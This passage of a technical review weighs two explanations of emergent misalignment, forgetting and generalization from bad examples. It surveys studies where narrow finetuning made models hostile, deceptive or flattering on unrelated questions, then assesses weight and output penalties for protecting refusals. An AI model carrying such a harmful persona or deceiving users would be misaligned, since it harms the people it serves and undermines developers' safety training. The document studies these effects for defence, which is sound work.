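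The evidence is weaker than it looks, because anything that makes a model more likely to produce harmful text will also make it resemble the pretrained model on harmful text, which the pretrained model never learned to avoid. A better test would check whether the finetuned model also resembles the pretrained model on questions where the pretrained model behaves well. The internal measurement has a similar limitation. It shows where a model falls along the line between two others, but not whether it has also moved off that line in a new direction.

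Giordani's comparison of gradients fits the generalization account at least as well as the forgetting account. In the chat model, the insecure examples and the teaching examples often produced perpendicular or opposed gradients, even though the answers were identical. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent behind an example and not only to its tokens. The opposition may be partly an artifact, since Giordani centered the gradients before comparing them. If centering meant subtracting the average over both datasets, any two distinct groups would tend to end up on opposite sides of that average. But if the model does learn about intent, it is learning something from the data as well as forgetting something.

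### Models without safety training

Emergent misalignment also occurs in a model that had no safety training to forget. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its training data, then trained it to answer every request. Before finetuning, this model scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of failures in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After finetuning on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained GPT-4o did.

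This is strong evidence that lost refusals are not the cause. A broader kind of forgetting is still possible, because the helpful-only model had learned to act as a useful assistant and could have lost that. Pretrained models have not learned to do this, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Nature* version of Betley's study found signs of emergent misalignment in them too.

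Reinforcement learning gave a different result, but it does not support the forgetting account either. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The helpful-only version, which had no safety training, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that the starting behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. Safety training therefore appears to have provided some protection, whereas forgetting could cause misalignment only in a model that had safety training to lose.

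The reinforcement learning result also makes imitation an unlikely explanation. In supervised finetuning, a model might pick up subtle traces of malice from the text of the wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the grader gives only a score for each answer, and this was enough to produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues infer that finetuning draws on something the model already represents.

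### Why a model would learn the broad lesson

The insecure-code data constrains only how the model answers coding requests. A model could fit it by writing insecure code and changing nothing else, or by becoming harmful in general. As in the two-weight example, many solutions fit the new data but differ in how they affect the old behavior.

Anna Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that training favors the broad solution. According to the summary of their argument in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions about pretraining text. The narrow solution does exist. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how Soligo's team tried to finetune without broad misalignment by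 adding a KL penalty to the loss.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appears late, after performance on the finetuning task has nearly leveled off, so stopping early often avoids it. This timing complicates the idea that being harmful in general is the easiest way to fit the data, since one might then expect misalignment to appear sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as the loss on the finetuning data falls. Both findings could be right if the last small improvements in fit bring most of the broad change.

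Wang and colleagues looked for what finetuning had strengthened inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They fitted it to activity on pretraining text because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining. Then they picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after finetuning and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten features had the most control over misalignment, and the most effective of them appeared to represent a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

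This brings the two accounts closer together. Giordani is probably right that the hostile text comes from pretraining. But a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, most of them harmless. A model that had merely lost its later training should imitate all of them again, whereas strengthening a toxic persona makes the model favor one kind.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect is generalization but reject the persona explanation. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before finetuning, they measured how far the chat model's activity for each prompt was from its average activity for the finetuning data. After finetuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

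That figure overstates how predictable the score for a single prompt is. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, which could account for part of the relationship. The insecure code dataset did not show this tendency.

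The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues compared versions of the same material, the misalignment rate was on average 52.5% lower for code than for advice or ordinary chat. For each finetuned model, they also extracted a "misalignment direction", the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Earlier work had found that these directions were nearly the same whatever the training data, but they found a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, and −0.04 between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

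Models that Li and colleagues simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character. It counts less against a weaker version of the persona account, in which finetuning makes a harmful character easier to evoke and prompts like the training data evoke it most.

Forgetting can also concentrate harm near the training data, because new learning interferes most with old items that share features with it. Such a concentration therefore does not by itself favor generalization over forgetting. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, present a similar pattern as a problem for continual learning. They finetuned a model that handles both images and text on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. Its misalignment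 score on unrelated questions about images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. On questions without images, the score after finetuning was 41.2.

Pretraining may also affect how widely a model generalizes from bad examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. The share of misaligned versions in pretraining had little effect on how far misalignment later spread for an easy task, but for a hard task, spreading to new domains seemed to depend on the misaligned version having been in the pretraining data.

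### Comparing the misaligned and pretrained models question by question

If finetuning mostly returns a model to its pretrained state, the misaligned model should be harmful on the same questions as the pretrained one, and to about the same degree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen2.5-32B finetuned on several narrow datasets. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, scored each answer for harmlessness, and compared each question's average score with the pretrained model's.

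| Questions | Finetuned models compared | Scores differed significantly | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 from the original study | 16 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 1,414 ordinary user questions | 5 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 320 from a harmfulness benchmark | 7 | 100% | 0.30 |

On the two large sets, the scores usually differed. The low figure for the original questions may only reflect their small number, since real differences are harder to detect in a small sample. The correlations show some resemblance to the pretrained model. Most were statistically significant on the large sets, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions.

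Even this resemblance may be only partly due to reverting. Some questions get harmful answers from almost any model, and these would raise the correlation whether or not finetuning had undone anything. Zhang and colleagues add that if the starting model determined the result, finetuning it on different datasets would make it fail on nearly the same questions to the same degree, and this did not happen. The starting model does matter somewhat, since its internal activity on a question, before any bad training, predicted 20–50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

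One result from the same study suggests that forgetting plays a role. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, pairing the same questions with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, as expected if models generalize from bad examples, but the upvoted answers caused some too. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice, so ordinary safety erosion is a more natural explanation for the part of the effect that both datasets produced.

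This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on correct advice was harmless. But GPT-4o had written those correct answers itself, so training on them probably changed the model very little. Human answers are further from what a model would write. Wang and colleagues also tried some human-written data, which caused broad misalignment only when the finetuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A control made of a model's own good answers may therefore underestimate how much the model would forget when trained on other data.

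### Tracing harmful answers back to the training data

Reddy and colleagues asked whether insecure code and harmful conversation push a model's weights in similar directions. They collected clearly misaligned answers from two models finetuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and one on Mistral-Small-24B. They computed and compressed the gradient in the network's last four blocks for each answer and for each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. They then scored each coding example by its gradient's average similarity to the gradients of the misaligned answers.

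They then calculated how often a random insecure example outscored a random secure one. If the gradients held no relevant information, this would happen half the time.

| Model | Before finetuning on insecure code | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

After finetuning, insecure code was more closely tied to harmful conversation than secure code was, strongly so in Mistral. Before finetuning, this difference was small in Qwen and slightly reversed in Mistral.

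The "before" column is a problem for simple versions of both accounts. If safety depended on a mechanism shared between code and conversation, as Giordani suggests, the first steps of training on insecure code should already push the model toward harmful answers. They should also do so if the model already represented insecure code and hostile talk as expressions of one character. Instead, the connection seems to form during training. The gradients at the starting point are therefore a poor guide to the final damage, as Peng and colleagues found for ordinary forgetting.

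The "after" column needs some caution because by then the models had trained on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, which could change their gradients for reasons unrelated to misalignment. The result also did not transfer reliably between models. When Reddy and colleagues used the finetuned Qwen to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the insecure example scored higher only 24.7% of the time.

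### Refusals, capability and coherence

A model that has forgotten its safety training should refuse less, but emergent misalignment often leaves refusals largely in place. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes models that still decline direct harmful requests while becoming more misaligned on open-ended questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but the finetuning had no strong effect on its answers to StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests.

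Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures these changes separately. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and flattery. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

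The score for each behavior is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behavior. A model that goes from 10% to 55% has used up half of the room it had to get worse, so its score is 0.5. The table gives averages over all the datasets, with the last three columns in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment (Δ) | Refusals | Capability | Coherence |
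| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Refusal rates changed little on average, and two of the clearly affected models refused slightly more often after finetuning. The control models showed almost no increase in misalignment. These results make it hard to attribute most of the effect to lost refusals or to finetuning itself. The averages could still hide larger drops in refusals on particular datasets or kinds of request.

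Capability mostly held up too. Ministral is the main exception, and Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its high score may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model will also give more false answers. Coherence fell in every model, often substantially. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers from the misalignment scores, so they do not directly inflate those scores, but the remaining answers may be unrepresentative.

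The breakdown also shows that a single misalignment rate can miss a lot. Finetuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the original eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of finetuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior, most often deception. If all of these models were returning to the same earlier state, models finetuned from the same original should have had similar profiles. But the comparison mixes different original models, so it is only suggestive evidence against that explanation.

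### How quickly the damage can be reversed

Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Good examples on unrelated subjects could also work. Fast recovery was one of the arguments for treating lost refusals as a surface change, and it could also be used here to argue that the aligned behavior was still stored and only needed to be brought back.

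Rao and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the model had apparently responded partly to length. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. Gulati and Raval found that training their model on harmless examples reduced its misalignment considerably but did not remove it.

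Quick reversal is consistent with both accounts, because a model can learn to stop playing a harmful character and can also recover old behavior that was only suppressed.

### Changes in expressed values

Finetuning can also change a model's opinions when the data contains nothing malicious. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They started from pretrained models, which had no trained values to forget. At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

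Two ordinary instruction datasets moved the same 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers on immigration in different directions. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 and that of a neutral answer by only 0.01. These shifts match the datasets, where 72% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

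The models had picked up the attitudes in data meant to teach them to follow instructions. Forgetting cannot explain why this off-target change moved the models toward those attitudes. But this case is simpler than emergent misalignment, because the training data included answers on related topics that the models could imitate.

Later preference training, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers, usually changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers tend to differ in style rather than opinion. But support on climate change still rose by 0.20 to 0.27 with two of the three methods they tried. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO left it almost unchanged, probably because PPO penalizes KL divergence from the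 model's starting point.

### What each account explains

Generalization from bad examples explains most of emergent misalignment. Only generalization explains why the effect appears in models without safety training, and why models give harmful answers while still refusing most harmful requests. It also explains more naturally why, in the teaching control, a sentence of context made the same insecure answers harmless to train on. The value studies show that models absorb attitudes from data that nobody meant to teach, but they don't show that narrow data makes models hostile.

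Forgetting explains a smaller part of emergent misalignment than generalization does. It is the best explanation for the mild misalignment after training on popular chemistry answers, and it may account for some of the weak resemblance to the pretrained model. Forgetting and generalization can also occur in the same training run. Bad data could teach a harmful pattern while the weight changes weaken whatever would have suppressed it, and this would be hard to distinguish from either process alone.

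Neither account predicts which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Qwen3.8-27B was almost unaffected, possibly because LoRA could not modify an important part of its unusual architecture.

A remedy designed for forgetting might still help against generalization. Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to look for the narrow solution, and such a penalty does not depend on why the model's other answers would have changed. But it can only preserve behavior the model already had, so its value depends on how well the original model behaved and which prompts the developer includes.

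## Does protecting important weights preserve behavior?

Elastic weight consolidation limits how far new training can move each weight, with a tighter limit on the weights that mattered more for the old task. A developer could use it to identify the weights that refusals depend on, then steer a customer's finetuning toward the others. How well this works depends on whether one importance score per weight is enough to describe a behavior.

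### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived the method by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For old data D_old followed by new data D_new, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) + constant.

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second is the old task's posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. It contains all the information the old data provides about the weights, so a learner that kept the whole posterior could discard the data without forgetting anything.

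Nobody can store that distribution for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues made two approximations. They treated the posterior as a Gaussian centered on the old weights θ*, with the Fisher matrix setting how quickly the probability falls off in each direction. They then kept only the diagonal of the matrix, which ignores interactions between weights. The logarithm of such a Gaussian is a sum of squares, so training minimizes

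L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring of stiffness λF_i. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains that λ is the number of old examples in the strict derivation but a setting to tune in practice. It also corrects the method for sequences of three or more tasks. The original version adds a separate penalty for each task, which counts the earliest data twice from the third task on, because the second task's weights already reflect the first penalty. The corrected version uses a single penalty around the latest weights, with the Fisher values added up. A developer who finetunes one model several times in a row would need this version, which *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) adopts for LoRA.

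The original experiments on elastic weight consolidation used images of digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. A network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the first task. A plain L2 penalty, which penalizes changes to every weight equally, preserved much more of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second one properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network retained the first task and learned the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Without the penalty, the total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game. With it, the agents learned several games, though they did worse than ten separately trained networks. These agents also had a replay memory for each game and a few game-specific weights, so their performance did not depend on the penalty alone.

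### The penalty in the two-weight example

In the earlier example with two weights, the Fisher values are 10 and 0.1. With λ = 1, training minimizes the new loss plus the penalty,

½(a + b − 1)² + ½(10a² + 0.1b²).

Setting both slopes to zero gives 10a = 0.1b = 1 − a − b, so b = 100a and a = 1/111. The table compares this solution with plain gradient descent and with an L2 penalty strong enough to give the same loss on the old task. Before finetuning, the loss on the new task is 0.5.

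| Method | (a, b) | New loss | Old loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, λ = 1 | (0.009, 0.90) | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| L2 penalty | (0.09, 0.09) | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The L2 penalty protects the old task equally well but reduces the new task's loss by only a third, because it penalizes changes to b as strongly as changes to a.

In this example the penalty is identical to the old loss, so training with it gives the same weights as training on the old and new data together (full replay). The same holds whenever the old loss is exactly quadratic and the penalty uses its full curvature matrix. More generally, Huszár describes the penalty as an approximation of the old loss that is accurate near the old weights. Training with the penalty differs from full replay only where that approximation fails, which can happen when the weights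 move far, interactions between weights matter, or the Fisher estimate is poor. It can fail badly, as in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where replaying a fifth of the old data preserved far more than elastic weight consolidation did.

### Sensitive directions that mix many weights

Suppose instead that the old loss is 5(a + b)², so only the sum of the weights matters. Both diagonal Fisher values are 10. Raising both weights by 0.5 increases the old loss by 5, but the diagonal formula predicts 2.5, so the penalty is too weak. Raising a by 0.5 and lowering b by 0.5 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the formula again predicts 2.5, so the penalty discourages a harmless change.

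The error grows with the number of weights. If a sensitive direction is spread evenly over 1,000 weights, moving along it raises the old task's loss by 1,000 times as much as the diagonal estimates. The formula would still be right on average for random movements, but Peng and colleagues found that new-task updates line up with the old task's most sensitive directions, where the diagonal is least accurate. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing upper limits on forgetting. When the off-diagonal entries are large, the limit is higher for elastic weight consolidation than for a method that approximates the full matrix.

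Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher importance scores by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on low-scoring weights hurt performance less than uniform noise, so the scores do help identify which weights matter. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, was just as harmful as noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that the method treats some weights as unimportant with too much confidence.

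Keeping some of the interactions does not always help. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty to LoRA's two matrices and found that a richer approximation, which includes interactions within each matrix, did no better than the diagonal one. They suggest that LoRA's structure may be part of the reason, since the richer approximation becomes much simpler once the two matrices are multiplied together.

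### Estimating the Fisher values

The exact Fisher calculation covers every possible answer to each old input, weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, so researchers use estimates that need less computation. One samples a single answer from the model for each input. Another, called the empirical Fisher, uses the answer in the training data. A third sums the gradients of a batch before squaring them, which lets opposing gradients cancel.

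van de Ven compared these on a small image network that learned five pairs of categories in turn. Final accuracy was 69.5% without protection, 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.8% with sampled answers, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 83.4% with the batched version. The exact calculation on only 500 examples reached 84.6%, so it seems better to use less data than a cruder formula.

Those figures use the best λ for each version, and the best values can differ by orders of magnitude. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model, where rescaling each task's Fisher values to an average of 1 would have changed the penalty's effective strength by several orders of magnitude. A λ copied from another paper therefore gives almost no indication of how strong the penalty will be.

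The empirical Fisher could seriously underestimate how much a weight matters for refusals. In the earlier one-weight model, which refuses with probability 0.99, the exact Fisher information is 0.0099. The empirical version uses only the refusal in the training data, which the model already predicts almost perfectly, and gives 0.0001. If the model later drops to refusing half the time, the quadratic formula with this value predicts a divergence of 0.001 nats, when the true figure is 0.64. Sampling answers from the model gives the right value on average, but 99 samples in 100 would be refusals and give the same 0.0001.

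*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the squared size of its output gradient, so examples the model fits well hardly count, even though later training can still make the model forget them. Dividing out that size raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, by 2.0 percentage points over the standard version (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Wiest did not test refusals, but a well-trained chat model is very confident in them, so they are the kind of behavior the standard version would neglect.

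Synaptic intelligence is a related method that avoids the Fisher matrix. During the original training, it records how much each weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss, then uses that as the importance score. The method can't be used without this record. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) ruled it out for that reason as a way to protect knowledge learned in pretraining.

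### Tests on language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied the penalty to all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter chat model. They trained it further on Lithuanian web text and estimated the Fisher values from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in English. Without the penalty, accuracy fell substantially, often in Lithuanian as well as English. With the penalty, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. It kept its mathematical ability, which the Lithuanian text did not exercise, only when λ was above about a million. Above 10¹¹, the model barely changed.

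This is encouraging because the exam questions protected abilities that they did not test directly. But there was no comparison with an L2 penalty or a lower learning rate, so the benefit may have come mostly from moving the weights less rather than from choosing which ones to move.

Sliwa and colleagues made that comparison. They finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school math with LoRA, using a mild and a strong setting for each penalty, and measured general ability on three commonsense and science tests.

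| Method | General ability | Math |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA alone | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Fisher penalty, mild | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| L2 penalty, mild | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Fisher penalty, strong | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| L2 penalty, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |

At the mild setting, the two penalties were practically equal. The Fisher values helped at the strong setting, where the L2 penalty preserved slightly more general ability but lost much more of the math. The math scores varied by a few points between runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

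Combining the penalty with LoRA is complicated because the matrix B is zero at the start of training. Changing A then has no effect on the output, so all of A's Fisher values are zero. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a short warm-up before measuring the Fisher values to avoid this.

Zhao and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of medical text. Average accuracy on five general tests fell by 3.5 points with no protection, 1.4 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 0.9 with replay. Replay's advantage over EWC came entirely from one test, on which replay raised accuracy. On the other four, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points with replay and 1.9 with EWC. EWC also interfered less than replay with learning the medical text. Perplexity on that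 text (lower is better) fell from 9.5 to 7.6 with no protection, 7.8 with EWC and 8.3 with replay.

The same study got its best results by using the Fisher values to choose training documents rather than to penalize weight changes. That reduced forgetting to 0.4 points and perplexity to 6.2. A developer who offers finetuning as a service could in principle filter a customer's data similarly, though the customer might object to losing some of it.

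The penalty did less well at protecting facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* measured how well a model kept facts it already knew while learning new ones. Accuracy on the old facts peaked at about 0.93, then fell to 0.780 with ordinary finetuning and 0.826 with elastic weight consolidation. The model learned the new facts equally well with either method. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on the old facts to 0.869 but lowered accuracy on the new ones from 0.948 to 0.444. In *GAIN* (2026), raising the penalty strength λ a hundredfold on GPT-2 Large turned a 3.3% loss on earlier domains into an 11.7% gain, while the improvement on new domains shrank from 24.1% to 14.7%.

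*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that the penalty gave a better trade-off in small models whose pretraining was designed to find flat minima. This agrees with the digit-recognition results of Mirzadeh and colleagues.

### LoRA and merging

LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. Those directions are chosen without regard to the old task, and LoRA does not limit how far the weights move along them.

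*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning on code and math. After instruction training on code, the general ability score was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full finetuning. For math, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full finetuning. The title suggests that LoRA may forget less simply because it learns less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA still forgot less when both methods fit the new task equally well, so learning less is not the whole explanation. But at large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full finetuning. The LoRA models trained at those rates had many "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in the weight matrices that do not line up with the pretrained ones.

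LoRA is a useful default, but it doesn't reliably preserve behavior. In the experiment on known facts, it did slightly better than elastic weight consolidation, with a final score of 0.834. It is clearly not enough to preserve refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA at rank 8 even for ordinary finetuning, which still severely weakened safety on two of three tasks. Adding elastic weight consolidation or merging helped unevenly.

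Merging combines the old and new weights after finetuning, most simply as a weighted average, αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new. In the two-weight example, the halfway point between the start and the plain solution is (0.25, 0.25), with an old loss of 0.32 and a new loss of 0.125. Going half the distance removes three quarters of the damage and keeps three quarters of the learning, because both losses are quadratic. But averaging can only produce points on the straight line between the two models, so it can't reach the much better solution near (0.01, 0.99).

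The tradeoff is not always this good in real models. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), raising the original model's share of the average from 10% to 40% improved an OLMo model's general score from 24.5 to 26.4 but lowered its math score from 28.7 to 20.4. *Forget About It* (2025) merges in earlier checkpoints during training, so the model can continue training from the averaged weights. Llama 2-7B lost nearly all its math ability when it was trained on law after math. Merging recovered much of that ability while still improving the model on law. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method was only slightly better than a carefully chosen lower learning rate.

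### What importance means for a disposition

Most of these tests protected knowledge or skills, where a sample of exam questions represents the rest of the exam fairly well. Refusal of harmful requests is harder to sample, because it should also hold for requests nobody has written down. The Fisher value of a weight is an average over the prompts the developer supplies. If a weight matters only for malware requests, it gets no protection from a sample that contains none. If malware requests make up 1% of the sample, the weight's Fisher value is 1% of what it would be if they made up the whole sample. The sample also needs harmless requests that look harmful, or the penalty will not protect the model's willingness to answer them.

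Some evidence suggests that importance scores carry over between related prompts. Sliwa and colleagues found that Fisher values from just one of three commonsense and science datasets reduced forgetting on all three. It is less clear whether scores from one kind of harmful request would protect refusals of another kind, because Qi and colleagues found that refusals weaken unevenly across categories.

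For emergent misalignment, it is not clear which prompts a developer should use to measure importance, since the hostile answers appear on ordinary questions. If the developer uses ordinary conversations and the original model gives a hostile answer one time in a million, the one-weight formula puts the Fisher information for that choice at about 0.000001. The more reliably a model avoids hostility, the less the penalty protects that avoidance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that editing the weights after finetuning did not remove the misaligned disposition, and that none of the sets of weight directions tested could isolate it.

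Even if we could identify every weight that a model's refusals depend on, freezing those weights might not preserve the refusals, because finetuning could override them by changing other weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) froze the neurons most critical to safety and then finetuned the model. This preserved safety only when more than half of the neurons were frozen and the model was finetuned on ten examples. The paper suggests that finetuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen neurons. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes other work in which freezing small safety-related regions also failed.

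A small example shows how a route like this can avoid the penalty entirely. Suppose a model's refusal score is 4.6 − uv, where u and v are weights that start at zero, and a score of 4.6 means refusing 99% of the time. Changing either weight alone has no effect while the other is zero, so both have a Fisher value of exactly zero. Finetuning can then raise each to about 2.14 without any penalty, and the model will refuse only half the time. A penalty on the model's outputs would penalize this change on any harmful request in the developer's sample, whichever weights caused it.

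## Does keeping a model's outputs close to the original preserve its behavior?

An output penalty can compare the new model with the old one only on particular inputs, so the developer has to choose the prompts. Developers usually use the new task's own data because they already have it. A penalty computed on contract summaries, for example, directly limits changes only in how the model handles contracts, and any protection it gives to refusals is a side effect.

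### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, developed an output penalty for image classifiers whose original training data is no longer available. They first run the original network on every new-task image and record the probabilities it assigns to the old categories. They then add output units for the new categories, train those units alone for a while, and finally train the whole network on

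L_new + λ L_old, with L_old = −Σ y′_i log ŷ′_i,

plus a small standard penalty on large weights. Here y_i is the recorded probability of old category i and ŷ_i is the current one. The primes mark a rescaling, y′_i = y_i^(1/T) / Σ_j y_j^(1/T), which gives small probabilities more influence. With T = 2, the value they used, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.91 and 0.09. L_old is smallest when the network reproduces its recorded answers exactly.

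The recorded outputs may not make sense as descriptions of the new images. A network trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object has to spread its probabilities over them even when the image is a handwritten digit. These outputs still carry information about how the network behaves, but less when the new images look nothing like the old ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy a network lost on ImageNet, its original task, after learning each of three new tasks.

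| New task | Plain finetuning | Learning without Forgetting | Training on old and new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty prevented more than half of the loss when the network learned objects or birds, but only about a quarter when it learned digits. A network that also trained on the old images lost almost nothing, so learning digits did not require that loss. If chat models behave similarly, a penalty computed on a customer's data would protect refusals best when the data resembles harmful requests, which it seldom does.

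Li and Hoiem also tried using an L2 penalty to keep the weights themselves close to their old values, which gave a worse trade-off. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. Cutting the shared layers' learning rate to a tenth did worse on both tasks when the new task was classifying birds.

### Matching internal activations

A penalty can also apply to a network's internal activity. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a method called LDIFS, which minimizes

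L_new + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ_θ(x_i) − Φ_θ₀(x_i)‖².

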